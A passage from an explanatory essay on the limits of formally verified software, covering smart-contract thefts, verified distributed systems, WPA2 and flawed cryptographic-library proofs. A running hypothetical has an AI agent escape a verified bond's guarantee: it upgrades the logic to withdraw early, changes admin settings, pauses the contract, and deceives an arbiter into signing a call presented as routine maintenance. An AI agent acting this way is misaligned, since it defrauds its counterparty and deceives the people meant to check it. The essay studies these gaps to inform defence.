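round trip:    swap x of A for B, swap the B back for x′ of A   ⇒   x′ ≤ x
share value:   for every f:   price of one share after  ≥  price before
```

The simplified pool fails both tests. It breaks the round-trip rule in the first row of the table, where the customer pays 162 and gets back 170. It breaks the share-value rule one step earlier. The first swap reduces the product of the balances from 361 to 181 although nobody has redeemed a share, so each share has a claim on less. With correct rounding, the pool passes both tests.

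The share-value rule is better for a depositor than the round-trip rule. It covers deposits and withdrawals as well as swaps, and it holds over any number of calls, as the no-exit rule does. The round-trip rule does not cover a loop through three tokens, in which a customer swaps A for B, B for C and C for A.

A prover would not need the attackers' preparations to find the violation, because it can start from any state the specification allows, including a pool of 18 units. But a specification author who thought such a small pool unrealistic could easily have added a precondition that the pool hold at least a million units, and both rules might then have passed.

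It is less certain that the prover would have finished. D has no simple closed form, so the code approximates it iteratively, which solvers handle badly. For the next version, Balancer v3, Certora proved the round-trip rule for a simplified pool and added tests where the calculations were too complex for the prover. Certora concedes that the rule does not exclude every exploit. A simplified pool might still have been enough to find the 2025 flaw, because the rounding mistake was in the conversion step, before the pricing formula. The example above exposes it with a one-line formula.

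People had come close to the flaw several times. According to Brener and colleagues, a comment beside the conversion function said that there would be no rounding error unless a later contract redefined the conversion rates. No tool checked this assumption, which was written in ordinary words. None of the pools that OpenZeppelin audited in 2021 redefined the rates. On 20 September 2021, ten days after OpenZeppelin's second audit ended, the developers added the contract that did.

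Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) reports that the firm, another auditor, found the rounding problem in a related type of pool in October 2021. It could not tell whether the rounding was exploitable there, and recorded the finding as "undetermined severity". When it reviewed the vulnerable pools in 2022, the library with the pricing formula was out of scope. Trail of Bits adds that the industry did not see rounding as a serious risk in 2021, because the largest thefts came from stolen keys and missing access checks. By April 2025, Certora was writing that rounding mistakes, often of a single unit, had cost protocols over $100 million. Certora's 2022 result was still correct then for the properties people had thought of in 2022.

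Balancer could still pause some newer pools, which saved $19.3 million. BlockSec says that Balancer could not pause the others and that copycats joined the attack. With other rescues, Balancer recovered or protected $45.7 million. Anyone could exploit the hole, and nothing in these accounts suggests that Balancer left it on purpose, though the proofs would have looked the same if it had.

### MakerDAO's false equation

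Balancer had not claimed to have proved that shares keep their value. Since 2018, people had relied on a property of MakerDAO's currency DAI that they thought was provable. An attempt to prove it in 2022 showed that it was false.

People create DAI by borrowing it against collateral, and each such loan sits in a *vault*. Some debt has no collateral behind it any more, and MakerDAO as a whole is responsible for that. The "fundamental equation of DAI" says that every DAI in circulation matches some debt:

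sum of all DAI balances = sum of all vault debts + unbacked debt

The contract cannot update every vault each time interest is due. For each type of collateral *i*, it stores one total of debt without interest, Art, and one interest factor, rate. In the example that Barry and Kirstein give, interest of 5 percent a year for two years brings the rate to 1.05² = 1.1025, so somebody who then borrows 110.25 DAI adds exactly 100 to Art. In the contract's own variables, the equation becomes

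debt = vice + Σᵢ Artᵢ × rateᵢ,

where *debt* is the running total of all DAI and *vice* is the unbacked debt.

MakerDAO had verified the original contracts function by function. Such proofs establish what each function does to its own variables, and they can all hold while the equation is false. In 2022 the team stated the equation as an invariant and used Certora's prover to check it against the whole contract. The check failed on "init", the function that sets up a new type of collateral.

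The "init" function treats a collateral type with a rate of 0 as new and sets its rate to 1. The "fold" function adjusts the rate when interest is due, and can also lower it. Suppose there is one type of collateral, 100 DAI in circulation and no unbacked debt.

| Step | debt | Art | rate | Art × rate | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | holds |
| "fold" lowers the rate by 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | holds |
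| "init" sets the rate to 1 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 | fails |

In the middle row, the equation still holds after "fold" because the total debt falls along with the rate, but an Art of 100 remains and has no effect until somebody restores the rate. The prover's counterexample began in a similar state but did not include the steps leading to it. That state might have been unreachable, but the team knew the code well enough to recognise that "fold" could produce it. Barry and Kirstein are confident that no other route exists, since "fold" is the only function that can lower a rate.

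Outside users cannot call either function, so no funds were at risk. If governance had called them in this order, the vaults would have owed more DAI than existed. Borrowers would have struggled to find enough to repay their loans, and the price of DAI might have risen above its target.

The team had not proved that the running totals were right. That would have left a gap in a successful proof, but it did not weaken the refutation, because any violation of the simplified equation meant that something was wrong.

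### Euler's unenforced rule

Euler, a lending protocol on Ethereum, lost about $197 million on 13 March 2023. Its developers had written down the rule that would have prevented the loss. Paraphrased, the rule was that no action may leave an account with more debt than assets, after adjusting both for risk. anajuliabit, a developer who published a test that reproduces the fault, quotes it from a list of Euler's invariants. Euler's code had a function to check this, "checkLiquidity", which most functions that moved a user's funds called at the end.

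A function called "donateToReserves" lacked this check. It let users give some of their collateral to the protocol's reserves, so anyone reading it by itself would see a user giving money away. BlockSec remarks that ordinary users have no reason to do this, which may be why the missing check was easy to overlook.

The attacker deliberately became insolvent by giving away collateral. According to CertiK's *Euler Finance Incident Analysis*, the attacker's contract received 195.6 million collateral tokens and 200 million debt tokens in one step, then donated 100 million of the collateral tokens without reducing its debt. Euler offered whoever took over an insolvent account a discount on its collateral, which grew as the account got worse, up to 20 percent. A second account belonging to the attacker took over the first at close to the full discount. Veridise, a firm that audits contracts, explains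 that the attack needed both the missing check and the discount to be profitable.

The rule would have been easy to formalise, with one catch. "Every account is solvent" is not an invariant of any lending protocol, because a fall in the price of the collateral can make an account insolvent without anyone touching it. The rule has to be about actions:

```
for every f:   account solvent before   ⇒   account solvent after
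```

A check over all functions would have included "donateToReserves" even if nobody had thought of it. The rule fails in anajuliabit's test, which makes random calls and then looks for insolvent accounts. Removing the call to "donateToReserves" confirms that this function causes the failure.

Euler Finance's *Audits* lists Certora among the firms that reviewed the protocol, along with Halborn, Solidified, ZK Labs and Sherlock, but doesn't state which properties Certora proved or for which version of the code. The version matters because the developers added the donation function only in July 2022, a year after Euler Finance's *Euler smart contracts co-audited by Solidified and ZK Labs* announced an audit with no critical findings. They could add it because Euler Finance had designed most of the protocol as replaceable modules.

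Some auditors did read the faulty lines, as Michael Bentley, the head of Euler Labs, said after the attack. Today in the Markets, which reports his statement, counts ten audits by six firms. CryptoPotato reports that Omniscia, one of the six, said in its post-mortem that the function was outside the scope of its work. Sherlock, which audits and insures contracts, had reviewed the change and took responsibility for missing the flaw, according to Rekt's *Euler Finance*. On this evidence, Euler was an audited protocol that failed, and its correct specification existed only in words. There is no good reason to count it as a failure of formal verification, although Certora's place on the list of auditors makes that an easy mistake.

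Unlike Euler, the lending protocol Notional had a formal check for the fault that nearly ruined it, but the check was written incorrectly and passed. Notional let an account choose one currency for special treatment. If a user chose ether, deposited DAI and then switched the choice to DAI, the code counted the DAI twice, so 100 DAI of collateral supported loans as if it were 200. Notional's *Critical Bug Payout Report* says that the code had been through three audits and that the check was there specifically to detect this vulnerability.

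An outside researcher reported the bug, and Notional disabled the code within an hour. It lost no money and paid the researcher a $1 million reward. Immunefi's *Notional Double Counting Free Collateral Bugfix Review* says that the researcher had demonstrated, on a private copy of the blockchain, how to drain all 26.2 million DAI from one of the markets. A counterparty reading Notional's list of verified properties would have found one that should have ruled out this bug.

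### What verification has found

Unlike failures of verified contracts, faults that a prover finds before launch usually do not make the news. The best-documented successes come from Certora, which sells the prover and chooses which cases to describe, but it gives enough detail to judge them.

In a 2022 white paper, Certora describes a pool belonging to the exchange SushiSwap. The pool's invariant was that neither of its two tokens may run out while anybody holds shares. Swapping tokens and redeeming shares both preserved this invariant, but a third function, which redeemed shares and swapped the proceeds in one step, broke it and would have let a user drain the pool. SushiSwap fixed the fault. A per-function specification like the one in the bond example could have missed it.

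The same paper describes KashiPair, a lending contract that let anybody repay an insolvent borrower's debt and receive the collateral in return. The specification required repaid money to come in whenever collateral left the contract. The prover found that a user could break this rule by making the contract call itself, so that it paid its own money to itself and the collateral went out for nothing. A one-line fix refuses calls from the contract's own address. In June 2025, Certora reported correcting a flaw in how the infiniFi protocol pays users who withdraw.

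Trail of Bits' *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* (2024) accepts that proofs find bugs but doubts that they find bugs cheaper methods miss. The firm tested its fuzzer on two bugs well known as successes of formal verification, the false DAI equation at MakerDAO and a bug Certora had found in the lending protocol Compound. The Compound bug left some of a borrower's assets out of the collateral total, so the protocol could seize the collateral of a borrower who had plenty of it. Trail of Bits wrote each property as an ordinary program for the fuzzer to test. The fuzzer found a violation of the DAI equation in less than a minute on a laptop, and of the Compound property within minutes. The firm also says it had trouble finding any public bugs that only a proof had caught.

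The experiment's main weakness is that Trail of Bits already knew from Certora and its clients which properties were false. Trail of Bits also sells fuzzing, as Certora sells proofs. Still, the result counts against strong claims for provers. MakerDAO was already using fuzzing before 2022, so the decisive step was probably writing the equation in a form that a machine could test against the whole contract. Trail of Bits likewise puts writing good invariants at 80 percent of the work and calls the choice of tool secondary.

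Several objections to the claim that a proof rules out all bugs also matter to anyone relying on a certificate. Code may need rewriting before a prover can handle it, and the proof then covers the rewritten version. Trail of Bits cites the deposit contract for a major Ethereum upgrade, where the verifiers proved pseudocode they had extracted from the contract. Provers may follow a loop for only a fixed number of iterations. When a summary replaces a difficult function, as with Balancer's pricing formula, the proof depends on that summary being correct.

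Balancer v3 gives some idea of what a proof can leave for other methods to find. Certora's *Balancer V3* reports that in August and September 2024 the prover showed that the contracts satisfied Certora's rules. That December, Trail of Bits' *Balancer v3* (2024) listed 21 issues, three of which would have let an attacker drain the central contract that holds all the pools' tokens. The two firms may not have covered the same code, so the list does not show how many faults the proofs missed. The November 2025 attack did not affect v3, whose designers had simplified the pools and set a rounding direction for every calculation.

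Teams with a lot to lose keep paying for both formal verification and audits. Euler Finance's *Securing Euler* puts the security budget for the second version of Euler at about $4 million, which covered fuzzing, formal verification and outside audits, among other things. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) finds that auditors are using formal methods more as AI tools get better at them. As a result, more contracts should come with a proof, and more counterparties should have to decide how much assurance it gives them.

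Whether verified contracts lose less money than others is still an open question. Certora mentions hundreds of contracts analysed, and OpenZeppelin over 700 serious vulnerabilities found in its audits before launch, but neither figure comes with a rate of later losses or a comparison group. A fair comparison would be difficult because teams that pay for proofs also tend to pay for several audits, and because they hold enough money to attract the best attackers. It would also need a rule for what counts as a failure. If any theft from a contract with a proof counts, Balancer is one of the largest failures on record. Requiring a proved property to turn out false would exclude Balancer, Notional, Euler and MakerDAO.

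## What have bug studies of other verified software found?

Thefts from smart contracts are a poor sample of what goes wrong in verified software, because they mainly show the faults that attackers profited from. Researchers have also searched verified systems for faults of every kind. Fonseca and colleagues searched three distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers and have to work even when some of the computers crash or messages go missing. Such programs were attractive targets for machine-checked proofs because they are notoriously hard to write.

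### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

IronFleet and Verdi keep identical copies of a service on several servers so that it survives a crash. Chapar stores data on several servers and aims for *causal consistency*, meaning that a client who sees an effect can also see its cause. All three were research prototypes.

Fonseca's team read the code and the specifications, ran the servers while a fuzzer duplicated network packets and made disk operations fail, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They spent more than eight months looking specifically for protocol bugs. The developers confirmed every reported problem but disputed whether one was a bug.

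| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting code | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Verified protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The connecting code, which the paper calls the shim layer, is unverified and links the verified core to the network, the disk and the clients. In Verdi, for example, clients sent commands to the server as lines of text, and the server treated each newline as the end of a command. The team asked for a key whose name contained a newline followed by a second command. The verified core correctly executed both commands and the server sent two replies, but the client expected one, so its next request returned the answer to the previous one.

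Chapar's proof relied on the network delivering each message exactly once, but the code connecting Chapar to the network used UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. When the network delivered an old update twice, the server applied it again over a newer one, and a client could then read a reply without being able to read the request that caused it. Chapar's developers answered that causal consistency holds if the network behaves as the model requires. That is correct, but the guarantee doesn't cover users whose networks behave otherwise.

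One of Verdi's crashes occurred in code that a tool had generated from verified code. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that lists the missing requests called itself so many times that it ran out of memory. The list would have been right, but the proof did not cover how much memory the function needed. Fonseca's team reasonably counts this as a fault around the connecting layer rather than a protocol bug, but a user would still see a verified server crash.

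The tool bugs were in the programs around the prover. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's output at a line reporting no errors, so it missed a later line reporting that the prover had crashed. The IronFleet package also contained incompatible libraries that made the prover crash. Together, these faults made the tool accept any program, including one that asserted "false".

For comparison, the team sampled 555 bugs that users and developers had reported over one year in four widely used unverified systems. Twelve were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The totals are not comparable with those for the verified prototypes, which have far fewer features and users. The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is still meaningful, because the team looked for them specifically and protocols are a known weak point.

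### A request executed twice

When a client of a replicated service gets no reply, it can't tell whether the request or the reply was lost, so it often sends the request again. If the request is "add 1 to the counter", the servers have to recognise the second copy and ignore it. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it.

Fonseca's team changed seven lines of code to turn this protection off, and the altered server still passed verification. They then combined IronFleet's specification with that of a small counter program supplied with it, and proved by machine that a single "add 1" could leave the counter at any value. In the terms of the bond example, S already contained histories in which one request takes effect several times, and the seven-line patch added them to C.

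The developers agreed that the specification did not cover this and said they had already known. IronFleet's stated guarantee is *linearizability*, which means roughly that each operation appears to take effect at one instant, as if there were a single server. In the developers' view, this does not include executing each request only once, and the service running on top of IronFleet could filter out duplicates itself. They added a comment to the code to make the limit clear.

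Fonseca's team still counts the omission as a bug, because programmers who use such a library generally expect the protection. The two groups of experts understood one technical term differently, and nobody had broken a promise under the developers' interpretation. Fonseca's team admits that it did not notice the omission at first. A bank that built transfers on the altered server could pay the same bill twice, even though the server had a valid proof.

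The specification bug in Chapar was a one-word mistake in an example program. In the program, one client uploads a photo and then posts "Uploaded". A second client reads the post and, if it says "Uploaded", reads the photo. The program was meant to report a fault if the photo was missing, but it checked whether the *post* was missing, after already establishing that the post said "Uploaded". The check could never fail, so the model checker's verdict on the program was vacuous. The developers agreed to change the word after the team pointed this out.

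### A Wi-Fi key installed twice

Repetition also allowed an attack that a proof had not ruled out, on a protocol that billions of devices use. When a device joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers at Stanford University proved in 2005 that this handshake keeps the key secret and assures each side of the other's identity. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, of KU Leuven in Belgium, published an attack on WPA2 that violated neither property.

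The device installs the key when it receives the third message, and replies with the fourth. If the fourth message gets lost, the access point sends the third again, and the device installs the same key a second time. An attacker within radio range can force this by blocking the fourth message. Installing the key resets the counter that numbers the device's packets, so the device starts reusing numbers.

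WPA2 encrypts a packet *p* by combining it with a string of bits *k*, which it computes from the key and the packet's number. Two packets with the same number therefore get the same *k*:

c₁ = p₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = p₂ ⊕ k, so c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂.

The operation ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. An attacker who records both encrypted packets and guesses the content of one can work out the other without learning the key. Guessing is often easy because much network traffic is predictable.

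```
proved:     only the two parties know the key, and each knows who the other is
omitted:    no two packets use the same key and the same number
```

Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that the proofs did not model installing the key. The 2005 result was about agreeing on a key, but users cared about keeping their traffic private, which also depended on an instruction the proofs left out, to install the key again.

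Device makers fixed the fault by preventing devices from reinstalling a key that was already in use. No one had proved that this was enough until 2020, when Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a much larger model that included the packet counters, the repeated messages and the encryption of ordinary traffic. It was the first model detailed enough to reveal the attack, and they used it to prove that the patched protocol withstands it. The proof covers the protocol's design, so it doesn't show that any particular phone implements that design correctly.

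### Thirteen faults in cryptographic libraries

Cryptographic code is among the most heavily verified kinds of software, and a similar reuse of numbers was found there in 2026. The library hpke-rs, which encrypts messages to a recipient's public key, numbered them with a 32-bit counter that returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. A check was supposed to stop this, but it compared the counter with a value that no 32-bit number can reach. The library comes from Cryspen, a company that specialises in verified software, although this part had no proof.

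The fault is one of 13 that *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes in hpke-rs and in libcrux, Cryspen's main cryptographic library. Nine were in unverified code and four in formal specifications or proofs. Eleven of the 13 were new. Kobeissi uses "verification theatre" to mean a gap between what a project claims to have verified and what it has verified. *Verification Facade* (2026) continues this theme. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, sells cryptographic audits and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

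Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises the paper's five types of failure. The table pairs each type with a matching fault from the two libraries and their companion packages.

| Type of failure | A fault that fits |
|---|---|
| A processor behaves differently from the model in the proof | Where a processor lacked a certain instruction, the substitute code corrupted its results, so the same seed gave different keys on different computers |
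| Code that calls a verified function omits a check or mishandles an error | The verified decryption function correctly reported a damaged message, and the code that called it then crashed the whole program |
| The specification omits a constraint that users need | Anyone could turn a valid signature into a second valid signature |
| Code that joins the verified parts uses the wrong value or the wrong order | A check on incoming signatures tested the previous row's count instead of the current one |
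| The specification or the proof is itself wrong | The formal definition of a decompression step turned 0 into 832 |

The signature case is the closest to the bond. An ECDSA signature is a pair of numbers (r, s), and if it is valid, so is (r, n − s), where n is a fixed public constant. ECDSA itself allows both, but Bitcoin's rules require the smaller of s and n − s, because changing a signature can change a transaction's identifier. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* calls the omission of this restriction a defect and says the restriction has been standard practice for over a decade. Whether the omission is a bug depends, as with IronFleet, on what the user was entitled to expect.

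Another check in the library had no effect, for the same reason as the one on the message counter. The verifier for ML-DSA, a new standard for digital signatures, has to reject a signature whose numbers are too large. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) traces the fault to a constant that was doubled by mistake. In the smallest version of the scheme, the limit was 262,066 instead of 130,994, but the signature format can't represent a number above 131,072. An attacker with the signing key could therefore produce signatures that libcrux would accept and every correct implementation would reject. Cryspen fixed this in March 2026 and credited the discoverer.

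### Cryspen's answer, and four errors in the proofs

A week after the first findings, Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. Bhargavan writes that the guarantees cover only the verified modules and that everything else needs the same testing and review as any other software. Libcrux was young, with version numbers below 0.1, and not all of it was verified. Bhargavan admitted writing one of the faulty pieces of code and said that Cryspen had begun making its documentation more precise.

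Bhargavan also described nine years of experience with HACL*, an older verified library that supplies code to Firefox and Linux. The project generates about 135,000 lines of code from verified source and adds 1,800 lines of unverified C. The team twice found a bug in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C, typically on kinds of computer that the project did not test. This is among the better evidence that verification works, though it comes from someone who helped build the library.

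Bhargavan then wrote that no bugs had been found so far in libcrux's verified code, and said he was interested in hearing of any that the proofs should have caught. In reply, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* listed three errors. (Symbolic Software's posts now mostly refer to Cryspen as CE Labs.) A fourth followed within days.

The 0 that became 832 comes from the specification of ML-KEM, a standard way for two parties to agree on a secret key. To save space, one side squeezes numbers between 0 and 3328 into *d* bits, and the other expands them again by multiplying by 3329 and dividing by 2^d. To round a division to the nearest whole number, one adds half the divisor and then rounds down. Half of 2^d is 2^(d−1), but the specification added 1664, which is half of 3329 and belongs in the formula for squeezing. With *d* = 1, expanding 0 gives

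```
code:             (3329 × 0 + 1) / 2      =  0    (rounded down)
specification:    (3329 × 0 + 1664) / 2   =  832
```

The code was correct, but its specification was wrong. Trying to finish the proof would have exposed the mistake, because no sound prover accepts that a function returning 0 meets a specification that requires 832. Symbolic Software argues that a completed proof would have certified the code against the wrong formula, but the proof could not have been completed while the code was correct. Nobody had tried to finish it because the build settings made the verifier *admit*, or accept without checking, the module that connects the code to this specification. The specification of encryption also omitted a conversion step that the code performed correctly.

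The proof error was a false supporting statement that 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit. By default, the build skipped the file containing this statement because the file's proofs are slow. Cryspen's status table listed the file as fully verified, although a comment at the top of the file marked it as only loosely checked.

The fourth error would have survived even if every proof had run. A specification of the multiplication that certain Intel instructions perform defined the product of x and y as x times x, so that 3 times 5 comes to 9. The file hid this definition from the solver and supplied unproved statements about multiplication instead. Those statements describe ordinary multiplication, so they contradict the definition. Symbolic Software concludes that every proof resting on the file is worthless, because a prover can in principle derive anything from a contradiction. This seems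 too strong, because as long as the definition stays hidden, the solver works from statements that are true of real multiplication. Its conclusions about the code may well be right, but nothing guaranteed that they were.

None of the four errors made the running program compute a wrong result, so they don't contradict Bhargavan's statement about verified *code*, read narrowly. Kobeissi counts them as failures in the verified part because the documentation described those modules as verified. If the proofs never ran, as Symbolic Software says, the modules were not actually verified. Both sides could then be right about the code and still disagree about what users had reason to believe.

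They also disagree about how Cryspen checks changes to its code. Bhargavan says that every proposed change must pass verification of all the code before Cryspen accepts it. Symbolic Software says it searched the whole repository and found no automatic check that turned on the slow proofs. Bhargavan did not address the four errors because he was writing before they became public. Symbolic Software also says that Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes, then adopted them under the chief executive's name. Bhargavan asks reviewers to work constructively and to be patient while the company investigates.

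### The same gaps, better labelled

Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic code, but Amazon handled them differently. According to Red Sky Alliance's account of the study, Amazon runs its proofs automatically on every change and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on which kinds of processor. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, describes the project as covering "portions" of the library.

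Some of the limits are substantial. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* reports proofs only for inputs of certain fixed sizes, chosen to exercise every branch of the code. That is a larger gap than a copying mistake in a formula, but a user who reads the paper can test other sizes or decide that the risk is acceptable.

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes how Microsoft's engineers use a "verify" label in the source code of the company's SymCrypt library to show which parts the proofs cover. Such labels would have helped with the nine libcrux and hpke-rs faults in unverified code, but not with IronFleet, where the code was verified and a property was missing from the specification.

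### How strong is the pattern?

Kobeissi counted nine faults in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs, but this alone doesn't show that faults are concentrated outside the proofs, because the counts also depend on how much code lies on each side and how hard anyone searched there. Fonseca's study is stronger evidence, because all 16 bugs were in specifications, connecting code and auxiliary tools that typically came to only a few hundred lines, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. The HACL* figures show a similar pattern, as does an older test of 11 C compilers that Fonseca and colleagues cite. That test found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in the verified compiler CompCert, and the testers reported that CompCert's verified optimisation stages had none of the errors they found in the other compilers.

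Newer projects that verify more code still have this problem. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote and verified security software, including encryption and a chat client. The verifier proved 49,280 statements about the software but could not detect some defects. People found these only by comparing outputs with known answers, connecting the software to other implementations, or reviewing the specifications by hand.

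Proofs can also reduce how much of a system must be trusted. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reports proofs about the unmodified machine code of Signal, the encrypted messenger. Because the proofs cover machine code, the compiler does not have to be trusted. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but a reviewer has to read only the roughly 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor descriptions that the result depends on.

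Fonseca and colleagues attribute the good record of verified components to redundancy. A verified component can fail to do what its developers wanted only if the code contains a mistake and another mistake in the specification or the verifier hides it. Independent mistakes rarely match in this way. With the decompression formula, for example, the code was right, so a proof would have failed. The explanation is weaker when one person writes both the code and the specification, since somebody who misunderstands the requirement may make the same mistake in each. In the bond example, the agent wrote "migrate" and also chose the only property that anyone checked, so the two were not independent.

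## Who can override the code after the proof?

Even if someone independent of the agent writes the bond's specification, and the no-exit rule covers every function without exceptions, the proof holds only for the code given to the prover. The agent may be able to replace that code later, or the code may act on settings and signatures that other people control.

### The same address with different code

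Nobody can edit a contract on Ethereum after deployment, so developers who want to be able to repair one split it in two. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson, 2024) describes the usual method, the *proxy pattern*. Users call the proxy, a contract that keeps the same address and holds the money and data. The proxy forwards each call to a second contract that contains the logic. To upgrade, the developers deploy a new logic contract and store its address in the proxy.

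The bond could work the same way:

```
upgrade(new)
    if the caller is not the agent, fail
    logic = new

any other call
    run the code at the address stored in logic
```

Version 1 of the logic is the verified bond, without "migrate". On day 5 the agent deploys a version 2 whose "withdraw" does not check the date, calls "upgrade", and withdraws the 100 tokens. The proof about version 1 is still correct, but the contract now runs version 2.

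Including "upgrade" in the proof doesn't necessarily help. The no-exit rule requires that no call before day 30 lowers the balance, and "upgrade" passes because it moves no tokens. But checking single calls proves the rule for a sequence of calls only if the prover has checked every function the sequence runs, and after an upgrade, later calls can run unchecked code. A sound prover would reject the rule if it treated the stored logic address as unknown, because the address could then point to any code.

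### Settings, pauses and signatures

An *administrator key* lets its holder call functions that no one else can call. Suppose the bond stores its release day in a variable that the administrator can change. Every function satisfies the property "no tokens leave before the stored release day", including the one that changes the day. If the agent is the administrator and sets the day to 5, the verified code still runs, but the agent controls when it gets its money.

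A *pause function* stops some or all of a contract's operations until somebody lifts the pause. In the version of the bond where the counterparty can claim the tokens between day 20 and day 30, an agent that controls the pause can keep the contract paused for that whole period. No tokens move during the pause, so the no-exit rule holds, but the counterparty loses its chance to claim.

A *multi-signature wallet* is a contract that acts only when enough of its owners have signed. Suppose the agent, the counterparty and an arbiter own a wallet that holds the 100 tokens, and any two of them can spend from it. Some wallets can also use an Ethereum instruction called *delegatecall* to run another contract's code with the wallet's authority. That code can change anything the wallet stores, including its list of owners and the number of signatures it needs. The agent could persuade the arbiter to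 sign such a call by describing it as routine maintenance, and the call could lower the required number to one. The agent could then spend the tokens alone, even though the theorem "every payment carries the required number of signatures" would still be true.

Some contracts also rely on signers outside the blockchain. For example, the counterparty may accept the agent's work on a different blockchain, which the bond cannot read. A service called a *verifier* watches that blockchain and signs a message when the counterparty accepts, and the bond then releases the tokens early. The prover can show that early release requires a valid signature from the verifier, but not that the signed message is true.

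### KelpDAO: a genuine signature on a false message

On 18 April 2026 attackers took $292 million this way from KelpDAO, which issues rsETH, a token backed by income-earning ether. Holders can move rsETH between blockchains over a *bridge*, which locks tokens on one blockchain and releases them on another. KelpDAO's bridge used LayerZero, a messaging system in which each application chooses the verifiers that must sign its messages.

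According to LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), KelpDAO had once required two verifiers but cut this to one, which LayerZero Labs ran. A single account could change this setting. In March the attackers tricked a LayerZero Labs developer into installing malware, then reached the servers the verifier used to check what had happened on other blockchains. They altered two of these servers to send false data to the verifier but correct data to the company's monitoring tools. On the day of the theft they also overloaded an outside server, so the verifier had to rely on the two altered ones.

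The verifier then signed a message about a transfer that, as OpenZeppelin points out, had never taken place, and the bridge released 116,500 rsETH. LayerZero Labs found no sign that anyone had stolen the signing keys, so the signature was genuine, and the contract correctly checked it. The attackers succeeded by compromising the information the signer relied on.

Nobody, including LayerZero Labs, can upgrade or pause the core LayerZero contract on Ethereum. A counterparty that asked only whether this code could change would have been reassured. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) traces the weakness to a setting, outside the code audit's scope, that required only one verifier. At the time, $1.07 billion depended on that setting.

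LayerZero at first blamed KelpDAO for relying on a single verifier. KelpDAO replied that this was LayerZero's default. It also cited an analysis, reported in The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response*, which found that 47 percent of about 2,665 active LayerZero contracts used a single verifier. LayerZero later apologised for letting its verifier act alone for high-value transfers, and it now refuses to be any application's only signer. It still maintains in its report that KelpDAO had moved from two verifiers to one. Both accounts could be right, since KelpDAO may have switched to a setting that LayerZero's documentation recommended to newcomers.

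### Drift and Bybit: misled signers

Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, lost $285.3 million on 1 April. A council of five people administered it, and any two of them could make a change that took effect at once. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs how attackers got two of them to sign harmful transactions, probably by misrepresenting what the transactions did. A signed Solana transaction normally expires within minutes, but the attackers used a feature that keeps it valid indefinitely. The signatures they had collected became useless when Drift changed the council's membership on 27 March, but the attackers had new ones by 30 March.

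On 1 April the attackers submitted the signed transactions and became Drift's administrator. They listed a worthless token of their own as collateral, set its price through a data source they controlled, raised the withdrawal limits, and borrowed real assets against it in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes. BlockSec does not attribute the loss to a bug in the contracts or a stolen key. Drift's statement, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026), describes a "rapid takeover" of the council's powers.

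Rekt News' anonymous article *Wrong Attack Surface* adds that auditors noticed in 2024 that the administrator could list a new token with an unchecked price source. They rated this as informational because only the administrator could do it. They were assuming an honest administrator, as in the bond example.

The theft from the exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025 combined a proxy with a delegatecall. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) puts the loss at over $1.4 billion, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Bybit kept the money in a multi-signature wallet, made by Safe, that required at least three signatures. The wallet was a proxy and, according to BlockSec, stored the address of its logic in its first storage slot.

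In the Bybit hack, the attackers altered the web page on which Bybit's staff reviewed transactions. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) reports that the signers believed they were approving routine transactions but were replacing the wallet's logic with the attackers' code. After that, the wallet's old signature rule no longer applied. DL News reports that the investigators traced the malicious code to Safe's infrastructure and found no flaw in the wallet's contracts, and that Safe confirmed their findings.

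These accounts don't mention a formal proof of any of the contracts, so the thefts are not evidence against verification. A proof that the contracts followed their settings and checked their signatures would have remained true throughout the thefts. The thieves were also outsiders who needed weeks of deception to get an override, whereas the agent in the bond example already has one.

### How common are these powers?

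Qasse and colleagues examined over 44 million Ethereum contracts and found that 3 percent could be upgraded. Only 0.34 percent of those, roughly 4,500, had been upgraded. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) found a higher rate in a smaller sample of proxies, where 583 of 32,186, or 1.8 percent, had been upgraded.

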